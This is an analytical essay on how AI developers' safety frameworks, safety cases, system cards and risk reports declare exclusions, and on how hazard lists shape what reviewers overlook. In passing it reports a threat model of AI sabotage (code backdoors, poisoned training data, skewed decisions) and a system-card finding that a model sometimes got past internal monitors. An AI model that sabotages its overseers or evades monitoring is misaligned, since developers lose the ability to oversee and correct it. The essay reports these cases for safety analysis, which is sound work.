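# Declared exclusions in AI safety arguments and the blind spots they create or expose

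## What safety frameworks, safety cases and system cards are

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents arguing that those models are safe enough to develop and release. None of these documents covers every danger. The companies have to choose which harms, attackers, models and periods to consider, and they usually state some of those choices. A declared exclusion is a hazard, actor, system, setting or period that a safety document expressly does not cover. If a document leaves something out without saying so, that is an omission, which needs a different remedy. Engineers who build reactors and aircraft have had to make similar choices for much longer, and AI developers have borrowed some of their methods.

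Most declared exclusions in AI appear in four kinds of document: safety frameworks, safety cases, system cards and risk reports. These documents are easy to mix up because one company may issue several about the same model.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which severe risks it assesses, what thresholds it sets for them, and what it does when a model reaches those thresholds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued its first in September 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to write one. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply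 with it.

A safety framework stays in force longer than any one model it covers, and companies revise it over time. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is due for review at least once a year. The current edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, is the ninth in under three years, and any further change needs the approval of the company's board. A framework's readers include regulators, researchers and rival developers, as well as the company's own staff, who have to know when to stop and run more tests. They use the framework to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards before the company trains it further, uses it internally or releases it.

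Most frameworks tie that decision to capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the framework requires further assessment or safeguards. Developers derive the thresholds from threat models, which describe how a model could lead to a particular harm. Google's staff, for example, trace the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and then identify the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow them.

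OpenAI applied this procedure publicly in August 2026. Its framework requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the High threshold for hacking ability, and during development for one that reaches the Critical threshold. A model counts as Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of ability in an unfinished model called Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and it monitored every use of the model as an agent, including during training. Less than four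 weeks later, it publicly released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical, with stronger protections that are listed in its *Safety overview* (2026).

Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the thresholds counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release, on the ground that it should lack the abilities a severe scenario requires. A harm with no threshold therefore cannot hold up a model under the framework, although Google's policies for other risks might still stop a release.

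### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Car makers, health services and the people responsible for high-rise buildings have since adopted it. Each safety case covers only the use and setting it specifies. For example, an argument that a reactor is safe on one site does not automatically apply to the same reactor on a flood plain.

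The party that wants to operate a system writes the safety case for whoever can refuse permission. In the older industries that is often a regulator, while at Google it is an internal governance body. Google requires a safety case only once a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, the company's name for its upper tier of capability thresholds. The governance body must then find the remaining risk acceptable before the model is released to outside users. Models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research must also pass this check before high-risk uses inside Google.

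Feakins and colleagues criticize, from a safety engineering perspective, how AI developers use safety cases. Engineers begin a safety case with the first design and maintain it until they scrap the system, whereas AI developers mostly write theirs at the end, to justify a release. They give the example of an aircraft, which is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development; test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument for its safety. They concede that some recent work on AI safety cases briefly mentions the earlier stages. If they are right, the typical AI safety case leaves out the months in which the developer chose the training data and methods, and the developer can omit this period without saying so.

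Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) is close to a safety case in form. It argues for a single claim, that the company's models of summer 2025 posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It states at the start that it does not address harms in which deliberate human wrongdoing plays a central part.

### System cards and risk reports

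A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and their results. The developer's own staff write it, and customers and outside researchers can use it to learn what the company knew when it decided to release the model and chose its safeguards. A card can include unfavorable findings. For example, in its summary of the findings on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model controls its chain of thought (the working notes it writes before answering) better than its predecessor did, and that in adversarial tests it could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors.

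Anthropic added the risk report in February 2026. A risk report periodically assesses the catastrophic risk from all of a developer's models and safeguards together. It supports a broader decision than a system card does, which is whether the company should carry on as it is. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Its experts draft the text, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve it. The board and an oversight trust then receive it along with colleagues' criticism of it. They must also approve the report if the argument for carrying on relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose the danger anyway. The public gets a redacted version.

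These reports also use hazard analysis, the engineering procedure of listing how a system could cause harm and judging how likely and how severe each way is. One threat model in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) is sabotage: a powerful organisation relies on an AI model, for instance to write critical code, and the model uses that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions. The report lists eight pathways, including backdoors in code, poisoned training data for later models and skewed decisions inside a government, plus a heading for anything else. It gives priority to versions severe enough that they could raise the odds of a global catastrophe by roughly half. According to the report, sabotage is very unlikely if models cannot reliably do complex technical work and people review what they produce, but highly plausible if models do the work of senior engineers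 with very little oversight. The report puts the overall risk at "very low but not negligible". In August Anthropic raised its estimate for this kind of risk to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### Where the limits stand

In a one-paragraph scope section near the front of its framework, Google confines the framework to "possible severe risks stemming from high-impact capabilities" and refers other risks to its general practices for responsible AI. Google sets several narrower limits in footnotes, outside the scope section. In one, it defines misuse as harm by threat actors who use the critical capabilities of a released or stolen model. In the next, it restricts misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, to "specific scenarios". Further on,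 it reserves the right to skip a full capability assessment before a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance body accepts the risk.

In the introduction to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic restricts the policy to catastrophic risks, which it defines in a footnote as those involving the gravest harms that advanced AI could cause. Its examples include threats to humanity's existence and the destabilisation of global systems. In the same footnote, Anthropic declines to adopt any legal definition of the term and leaves its statutory duties to other documents. In the next sentence of the introduction, Anthropic describes the policy as "not designed to be comprehensive". The phrase refers to regulatory requirements rather than unlisted dangers, and the version of the sentence in the February Risk Report ties it to those requirements more closely.

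OpenAI has made a similar division. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, currently in three capability areas. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the new laws (OpenAI, 2026). Anyone who wants to know all of either company's commitments therefore has to read at least two documents.

In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote in its safety policy to exclude sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 Security Standard, the protections required for models that crossed certain capability thresholds. The footnote had previously expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", a much smaller group. In the policy's public version history, Anthropic (2026) calls the amendment a minor revision.

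System cards and risk reports have different limits, because they describe particular models at a particular time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September opens with the names of the models it covers, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. A card's coverage can grow after release. On 29 September, nearly four weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the model's card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

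A risk report has a coverage date, which may fall up to 30 days before publication, and Anthropic does not promise complete information about anything later. The LessWrong essay *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that the coverage date of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), 15 July, was before the company released Claude Opus 5. To address such gaps, the policy requires Anthropic to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public, though Anthropic judges whether a new model meets that description.

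Some limits appear deep in a report. The August report's section on misalignment starts on page 17, and the heading "Considerations outside the scope of this section" comes on page 69. Outside reviewers add their own limits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain at the start of their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that they worked from the report alone and that Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

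A limit can affect readers differently. An engineer who reads the footnote about insiders learns that the security standard does not require protection against a skilled, malicious colleague, and can work on that gap. A manager who hears only that a model meets the standard may assume that someone has already addressed it. When does a stated limit help people find a hazard rather than overlook it?

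## What counts as an exclusion, an assumption, a residual risk or an omission

How useful a stated limit is depends partly on what kind of limit it is. Anthropic's footnote about insiders, a danger that Google has reduced and then accepted, and a danger nobody has thought of all leave some harm possible. A reader can dispute the footnote and ask Google for its evidence, but has to search for the third danger.

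### Telling the four apart

A safety document states its exclusions, but nothing on the page reveals an omission, often because the authors never thought of it.

A residual risk is one that somebody has analysed, reduced and accepted. For example, when a Google model reaches a misuse threshold, staff add safeguards, test them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google lists the factors they weigh, including how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model, and what other public models can already do. If rival models are about as capable and have few safeguards, Google counts the risk added by its own release as low. Outsiders who disagree with that reasoning have an analysis to dispute. If a company accepts a risk without analysing it, that risk is an exclusion, even if the company calls it residual.

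An assumption is a statement that a safety argument takes as true without proof and needs for its conclusion. For example, Google assumes in its framework that no other group will put significantly more effort into AI research than Google does. Its testers normally have to allow for outsiders who work harder than they do at drawing dangerous abilities out of a model, but they may relax this requirement for AI research because of the assumption. They can therefore judge a model partly by how much it has sped up Google's own research. If a rival did put in far more effort, Google's experience could understate what the model can do.

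An excluded event can happen without making a claim false, whereas the claim may be wrong if one of its assumptions fails. For example, the claim that a model was secure against outside thieves is still true if a skilled employee steals the model. But if a rival gets much more out of a model than Google's staff did, Google's conclusion about the model may be wrong.

### Borderline cases

Companies often exclude a risk from one document and leave it to another. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy excludes harms short of catastrophe, which the company leaves to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. Whether anyone is watching those harms depends on what the other documents contain. A usage policy sets rules for customers, so it does little about harm that arises while customers follow them. Researchers may discover such a harm without anyone having to delay a release. If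 no document deals with the harm, the company as a whole has an omission, even if each document states its own limits.

A developer can also name a hazard without analysing it. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could automate research in fields where fast progress might threaten international security, and it lists energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic evaluates only AI research "for now", on the grounds that models are probably better at it than at research in the other fields and that their ability there is easier to assess. It adds that faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers. Energy, robotics and weapons research are exclusions rather than residual risks, because Anthropic does not evaluate them and listing them is no evidence that anyone has studied them. The choice also assumes that models will not automate weapons research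 before they automate AI research.

Footnotes that define an attacker are harder to classify. In May 2025 Anthropic used a footnote to name the insiders its security standard did not cover, so that footnote is a declared exclusion. The current policy has a threshold for models that could help "a well-resourced team" develop new chemical or biological weapons. A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhD graduates from top universities. It does not explicitly exclude anyone, but a reader may infer that Anthropic does not have in mind a government laboratory with a far larger budget and senior weapons scientists. The policy does mention teams backed by powerful states under its threshold for automated research, where Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against them. A useful test for such a footnote is whether a reader can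 tell which attackers it leaves out. If not, the gap is closer to an omission than to a declared exclusion.

Definitions can widen a claim too. In the next footnote, Anthropic compares a model's help with what a team could do using only the best AI models of 2023. This stops the company from arguing that a new model adds little because last year's model was nearly as dangerous.

Feakins and colleagues accuse AI safety cases of neglecting the development stage, which can be an omission or an exclusion depending on the author. Some authors omit the stage without comment. Others exclude it explicitly, such as Clymer and colleagues, whose framework several later safety cases follow. They state that they focus on deployment decisions and that their method could be adapted to decisions about further training. An exclusion can be honest and still leave too little support for the conclusion. Feakins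 and colleagues object to this one because they think that nobody can judge deployment separately from training.

### Sorting exclusions

Exclusions differ in what they remove. Some remove a kind of harm, such as the deliberate human wrongdoing that Anthropic left out of its pilot risk report, or an actor, such as insiders. Others remove part of the system. For example, a safety case for a coding model may not cover the product that a customer builds with it. Google excludes two settings, internal use and further development, by requiring safeguards against misuse only for external release. The coverage date of a risk report removes a period of time.

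Harms can also be excluded because they are not severe enough. In April 2026, Google narrowed this exclusion by introducing Tracked Capability Levels, a lower tier of thresholds for harms that are significant but not severe. So far it has set them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI research and misalignment, but not for hacking or manipulation. A model whose hacking ability could do significant but not severe harm therefore still reaches no threshold.

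Exclusions also differ in why they are made. In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that an operator may leave something out because it lacks the resources for a complete model. Other reasons are more common in AI documents, and each can be challenged in a different way.

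| Reason | Example | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Too unlikely | Nuclear analysts leave out fires started by earthquakes, believing that they add very little risk | Evidence that the event is more frequent, or that one cause could trigger several failures |
| Too mild | Google's framework covers only significant and severe risks | Growth in the number of people affected |
| Covered elsewhere | Anthropic leaves lesser harms to its Usage Policy and research | The other document does not deal with the harm |
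| Not yet analysable | Anthropic evaluates AI research first, partly because it is easier to assess | A workable test |
| Someone else's responsibility | Anthropic recommends industry-wide measures that it will not commit to alone | The others do nothing |

Engineers often use a fixed probability cut-off to decide whether a danger is "too unlikely" to consider. Whatever the cut-off, that judgement is a checkable claim about the world. But calling a danger "not yet analysable" doesn't indicate how large it is.

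### How engineers draw the limits of an argument

Safety engineers often draw an argument as a diagram so that reviewers can see where each limit applies. One popular convention, Goal Structuring Notation, was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. In the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a rectangle holds a claim and a circle refers to evidence. A context element defines the terms of a claim or limits its scope. An oval marked with an A holds an assumption, which the standard defines as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". A hollow diamond under a claim means that the author has deliberately not developed the argument for it, which suits a hazard that a document names but does not analyse.

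In one of the standard's examples, the top claim is that an industrial press is acceptably safe to operate within one particular plant. Context elements identify the design, the way workers operate the press, and the plant. The argument then addresses a list of identified hazards, such as the plunger trapping an operator's hands. Use of the press in a different factory is an exclusion, and the diagram makes that visible. A hazard missing from the list is an omission, and the notation has no symbol for it. The closest equivalent is an assumption in another of the standard's examples, drawn as a single oval, which reads "All credible hazards have been identified."

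Authors often add an exclusion because their evidence does not cover the whole claim. In that case, the standard advises them to weaken or restrict the claim, then work back up the diagram and reconsider every higher claim that depends on it. A developer who narrows the list of attackers in a footnote but leaves the headline claim of security unchanged has skipped the second step. Authors can also restrict a claim until it is useless, as in the standard's example of a system that is "safe on Tuesdays".

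An author attaches a context element once, and it applies to everything below it in the diagram. This works only if readers agree on what the element does, and Graydon (2014) argued in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* that they may not. In Graydon's hypothetical example, a context element refers to a list of hazards. One reviewer thinks the element only explains the term "hazard list" and sees nothing to check. A second reviewer, working on a lower part of the argument, takes it as a claim that the list is complete and believes someone has checked. Neither reviewer checks the list, so the system may go into service with a serious hazard missing from it. This can happen even though both reviewers act sensibly on their own reading of the element.

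Graydon proposed using context only to define terms and making completeness a separate claim. A redrawn argument for an insulin pump changes "credible hazards" to "identified credible hazards" and adds the claim that the hazard log contains all credible hazards, which somebody must then support with evidence. The 2021 standard is less strict and still allows a context element to limit a claim as well as define its terms.

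### Completeness uncertainty

Nuclear engineers use the term "completeness uncertainty" for doubt that comes from contributors to risk that an analysis leaves out. Their probabilistic risk assessments model how equipment failures, human errors and outside events could combine to cause an accident, such as damage to a reactor's core, and how often this might happen. Drouin and colleagues distinguish completeness uncertainty from two other gaps in analysts' knowledge. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers in the model, such as how often a pump fails. Model uncertainty arises where experts have no agreed way to represent something, such as how a pump's seals behave without cooling.

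Some of these missing contributors are known and others are not, which is roughly the difference between exclusions and omissions. An operator can deal with a known gap by extending the model or by carrying out a bounding analysis, a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the missing item would not add significantly to the risk. A bounding analysis cannot work for an unknown gap, because nobody can calculate an upper limit for a hazard they have not identified. For unknown gaps, Drouin and colleagues recommend other protection, such as safety margins.

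A bounding analysis shows roughly how bad an excluded hazard could be without studying it in detail, which moves the exclusion partway towards a residual risk. Anthropic gives no such bound when it sets its threshold for automated research. It explains why it evaluates AI research first, but does not estimate how large the danger from energy, robotics or weapons research might be.

Whether a gap is known depends on whose knowledge counts. Drouin and colleagues include among their examples of known gaps phenomena that analysts left out because they did not recognise that such phenomena might exist. That makes sense only if "known" means known to somebody. A hazard can be familiar in one profession and missing from another's list, and an outside reviewer may turn an omission into an exclusion just by asking about it.

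### What an exclusion does to a risk estimate

A low figure for the risks that a company has analysed is not a figure for the total risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed the difference in one equation. They were discussing fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, for which physicists had calculated minute probabilities. An expert's figure, they argued, is the probability of harm on the condition that the expert's argument is sound. The full probability also has to include the possibility that it is not:

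P(harm) = P(harm given the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm given it is unsound) × P(unsound)

A report might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the full probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. To support the guess about the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one and ten in every thousand biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction.

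An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Leaving something out is usually a fault in the model, because that is where the analyst decides how much of the world to represent. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues attribute the underestimate to a model that was too narrow, since the designers understood the theory but had neglected the contribution of lithium-7.

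An AI safety case can go wrong in many places. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a seven-part fragment of an argument that a model could not help hackers. If the parts are independent and all must hold, 95% confidence in the fragment's conclusion requires 99.3% confidence in every part. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the conclusion would drop to about 70%.

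The equation needs some care when the flaw is an exclusion. An argument that a model is secure against outsiders can be sound even if an insider later steals the model. But when someone relies on that argument to decide whether the model is safe overall, "sound" has to mean that nothing left out makes a material difference to that decision.

Consider an illustrative case with invented numbers. A developer puts the risk from everything in scope at 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. There is a 5% chance that a route to harm which the developer excluded matters after all, and a 1% chance of harm if it does. The full risk is then:

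(0.0001 × 0.95) + (0.01 × 0.05) = 0.000095 + 0.0005 = 0.000595

The total risk is about 0.0006, six times the stated figure, and most of it comes from the excluded route. Cutting the risk from the hazards in scope to a tenth would lower the total by only about 14%, whereas it would fall by about 42% if the developer investigated the excluded route and could halve the 5%.

Such figures are hard to obtain. Ord and colleagues concede that the chance of harm if an argument is unsound is the most difficult part to estimate, and Anthropic expresses its overall risk in words such as "very low", which can't be used in a multiplication. The equation is more useful for locating the doubt. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme case in which a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a level at which almost all the remaining risk lies in the chance of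 a mistake.

Ord and colleagues accept that a flawed argument may just as well overstate an ordinary risk as understate it, but when the stated probability is already tiny, almost any other value is higher. A flaw in a safety argument does not prove that the danger is real. A collider at Brookhaven in the United States ran for five years on a safety report that treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, though nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. The researchers who corrected the error calculated an even lower maximum for the risk. A second, independent argument reduces the possibility of error, because both would have to fail, but nobody can remove it completely.

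### Creating a blind spot and exposing one

A blind spot is a hazard that nobody responsible is analysing or watching, whether or not a document names it. An exclusion creates a blind spot when it draws attention away from a hazard that somebody would otherwise have examined. For example, a security team might stop testing for insider theft because the standard does not require those tests, and no other team might take over the work. An exclusion exposes a blind spot when it shows a reader that nobody is dealing with a hazard. Both definitions depend on what would have happened without the exclusion. If no one was ever going to test for insider theft, the exclusion did not draw attention away from it.

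The same declared exclusion can both expose a blind spot and create one. A weapons expert who reads that Anthropic evaluates only AI research "for now" can ask who is evaluating weapons research. An employee who reads the same statement may assume that colleagues are handling it. An omission gives neither reader a statement to question or rely on, but it is not a blind spot if another team is monitoring the hazard.

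Recording a gap is of little use if nobody has to respond to it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that whoever approves an AI system should write down what they do not understand about it and whether that matters. The approver would also have to show that each simplification in the argument is "true enough" for the decision. The proposal ties each gap to a named person, but the researchers have tried it only on paper, in one case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code. Nobody has yet taken the tests they designed to assess the decision-maker's understanding.

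## How a list of hazards changes what people look for

People who approve or review a system usually start from a list of hazards that someone else wrote. Psychologists have studied the effect of such lists since the 1970s and have found that people underrate whatever a list leaves out, even when warned that it is incomplete.

### The car that would not start

The best-known experiments used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. Engineers use fault trees to estimate how likely a failure is. A tree for radioactive waste in a salt deposit, for example, might have one branch for leaks through groundwater and another for a meteorite strike. Somebody has to decide which branches to include, and Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978), tested whether readers notice when large ones are missing.

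The experiment used a familiar failure, a car that does not start and so delays a trip by at least a minute. College students looked at a tree of possible causes and estimated how many of every 100 such delays each branch accounted for. The full tree had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, mischief, and "All Other Problems". Two more groups received trees that lacked three of these branches, without being told. Every group read in the instructions that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", which was why the tree included "All Other Problems".

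Students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of delays to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to all other problems. If students who saw the pruned tree, which lacked the first three of these branches, had judged consistently with them, they would have added the missing share to "all other problems", for a total of 46.8%. They gave it 14.0%, according to the figures in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). The last column below shows how much of the missing branches' share people did move.

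| Who, and which branches were missing | "All other" on the full tree | "All other" on the pruned tree, if consistent | "All other" on the pruned tree, actual | Part of the missing share that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

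Most of the missing share went to the branches that were still on the diagram. On the first pruned tree, for instance, the students answered almost as if ignition faults and the other deleted causes did not exist. The battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%, exactly the figure you get by deleting the three branches from the full tree and scaling up the rest to 100%. The same calculation gives 12.8% for "all other problems", close to the students' 14.0%.

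The mechanics were professionals averaging about 15 years' experience. Slovic and colleagues call them "almost as insensitive" to the missing branches as lay people, which seems a little harsh. On the same pruned tree, the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while the students moved 16%. If the mechanics had simply rescaled their figures, "all other problems" would have received less than 10%, and they gave it more than twice that. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the size of their advantage is uncertain, and they still left more than half of the missing share unaccounted for.

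The researchers found the same pattern in a second study. They also found that people shown a pruned tree gave lower estimates of the risk of starting failure from all causes than people shown the full tree.

The consistent figures in the table come from other people's guesses, not from repair records. The experiment therefore shows that the groups disagreed, but not that readers of the full tree were right. For example, the mechanics attributed 2.5% of failures to mischief, half the students' figure.

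### Why people underrate the missing causes

One explanation is availability. People judge a cause to be common if examples of it come to mind easily, and a diagram with no ignition branch brings few ignition faults to mind. Dubé-Rioux and Russo applied this explanation to professionals in a 1988 paper, *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*.

Readers might have better reasons for their answers, though. It may be unclear where a cause belongs. One person could count a corroded battery cable as a battery problem and another as a starting problem, so readers may reasonably assign some of the missing share to a remaining branch. They may also trust that the person who drew the tree included every major cause, which would make a small figure for "all other problems" sensible.

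Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations: credibility, availability and ambiguity. They varied the credibility of the story that accompanied the tree, separately observed which causes people could think of, and checked how people sorted causes into categories. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity adds to the problem when the tree's designer cannot eliminate it. Credibility accounted for none of the shortfall, even though participants had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like.

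This suggests that telling readers to trust a list less would not help them much, because they still would not know the missing causes. But I would not extend the result to trust in institutions.

 A cover story in an experiment carries far less authority than a long report that a chief executive has approved.

Tversky and Koehler proposed a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994), in which people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "An accident" covers the same deaths as "a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", but people generally judge the longer description to be more likely. Brenner and Koehler distinguish explicit categories, which list their components, from implicit ones, which do not. "All other problems" is an implicit category whose name doesn't indicate what it might contain.

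In the theory, each description has a level of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is then:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose the hazards on a list have a combined support of 60 and "anything else" has 10. A reader would put the probability of "anything else" at 10/70, or about 14%. If the reader then thinks of three specific hazards under that heading, each with a support of 8, the probability rises to 24/84, or about 29%, even though nothing about the system has changed.

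Spelling out a category does not always have this effect. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski suspected that people interpret a category narrowly, in terms of its typical members. They compared short descriptions with spelled-out ones, varying how typical the named examples were, and their results contradicted support theory's prediction. The choice of examples may therefore matter when a safety document gives examples of the risks it excludes.

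### How the number of categories matters

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, identified another influence that, they argue, the earlier explanations cannot fully account for. They think people typically start by giving every listed category an equal probability, then adjust too little for what they believe. For example, someone judging whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week might start from one half if the options are "Sunday" and "not Sunday", but from one seventh if they think of each day separately.

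If students gave every branch an equal share, each would get one seventh, or about 14%, on the full car tree and 25% on a pruned tree with four branches, which is 1.75 times as much. On the first pruned tree, students raised "all other problems" to 1.8 times its earlier figure, though they needed to raise it to six times that figure to be consistent. On the second, they raised it to 2.9 times, so equal shares can't be the whole explanation.

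A simple model treats a person's answer as a weighted average of their real belief and an equal share, where n is the number of categories and w is the strength of the pull:

judged share = (1 − w) × real belief + w × (1/n)

Anthropic's February risk report lists eight pathways to sabotage and adds a heading for anything else. Suppose a reader believes that 30% of the danger lies outside the eight pathways, and let w, the weight their estimate gives to an even split across the headings, be 0.4. With all nine headings on the page, the reader would give "anything else" about 22%. With only two headings, "the eight pathways" and "anything else", the same reader would give it 38%. These invented numbers illustrate a drawback of long lists. Each new entry makes people consider one more hazard, but it also reduces the share they assign to whatever is still missing.

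The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a preregistered replication of a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich, mostly reproduced the original results, but the effects were weaker and did not appear on some questions.

### What reduces the error

In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about a field were less biased by a pruned tree, but still did not adjust completely. Fox and Clemen also found less bias among people who knew more about the subject, but top experts in decision analysis were still susceptible to it. General skill in assessing risks apparently does not substitute for knowing how the particular system fails. That is a problem for AI developers, because nobody has the kind of experience with a model more capable than all earlier ones that a mechanic has with cars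 that won't start.

Prompting people to think through the missing possibilities also changes their answers. In one experiment, 32 men who had planned searches considered a fictional missing person. Those who first went through five ways the person could have left the search area thought this more likely than those who first went through scenarios inside the area. Their estimates were not necessarily more accurate. Most planners' probabilities for the separate scenarios added up to more than their overall figure, and a planner who overrates the outside scenarios could send searchers away from the right place.

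General warnings seem to help only somewhat. In a related experiment on overconfidence, Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more frequent and what the odds were that their answer was correct. More than half of the odds they gave were above 50 to 1. Another group first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and on matching confidence to accuracy, and about a third of their odds were still 50 to 1 or higher. At those odds, at least 98% of the answers should have been correct, but only 83% were.

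### From silent omissions to declared exclusions

The researchers did not tell participants which branches they had removed from the car fault tree. No published experiment appears to have removed a branch, told readers which one, and measured how they responded. The fault-tree results therefore directly show the effect of undeclared omissions, but they are only indirect evidence about declared exclusions.

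The results are more informative about general disclaimers. Every participant read that the categories were probably incomplete, yet the students moved only 16% to 28% of the missing share. A safety framework that says other risks may exist, or promises to look for them, may have just as little effect on readers' estimates. The disclaimer could have helped a little, but every group received one, so its effect can't be measured.

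To use Ord and colleagues' equation, someone has to guess the chance that an argument is flawed. The same bias could make that guess too low, because the person guessing has often just read the developer's own list of hazards.

If readers overlook missing hazards mainly because of availability, meaning that those hazards do not come to mind, naming one should help more than a disclaimer. A reader who learns that a fault tree excludes ignition faults will at least think of them. Anthropic's footnote on insiders names a group of people but does not describe how they might steal a model, and support theory suggests that listing a few concrete routes would affect readers more. However, readers also tend to divide probability equally among the listed branches, and an excluded hazard usually shares a single branch with everything else that is missing. Naming the hazard would therefore probably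 recover some of its missing share, but not all of it.

Naming a hazard could also make people overestimate it. Slovic and colleagues argue that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it easier to imagine, and so seem more dangerous, whatever the evidence indicates. They describe how leading researchers on recombinant DNA, who combine genes from different organisms, publicised the remote risk of contamination by newly created organisms and soon regretted it. If a developer names an exclusion without indicating how large the risk is, readers may judge the risk by how vividly they can picture it. A bounding analysis would give them a better basis for judging it.

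The evidence is also limited because participants in the car experiments wrote down percentages and did not have to find a fault. A reviewer who attributes 14% of the risk to a hazard will presumably spend less time on it than one who attributes 47% to it, but the experiments did not test this. Even a reviewer who rates an excluded hazard as serious may leave it to someone else.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving three groups of reviewers versions of a safety case that differ only in how they treat one serious hazard. The first version would omit the hazard without comment, the second would have a sentence excluding it, and the third would include it as an unfinished part of the argument. The researchers could then compare the groups' estimates of total risk and count how many reviewers in each group asked the developer about the hazard.

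## Leaving out whole kinds of harm

The broadest exclusion a developer can make is to leave out a whole kind of harm, and the large developers differ in which kinds they cover. Every framework in the table below covers chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google set thresholds for hacking, but Anthropic doesn't. Of the three, only Google has a threshold for manipulation, meaning the misuse of a model's power to influence people in ways that cause large-scale harm.

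| Developer | Edition | Covers | Leaves out, or sets no threshold for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misalignment in high-stakes settings; automated research | Cyberattack; manipulation; nuclear and radiological weapons |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattack; AI that improves itself | Manipulation; nuclear and radiological weapons; loss of control |
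| Google | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | No whole kind of harm named in the other rows |
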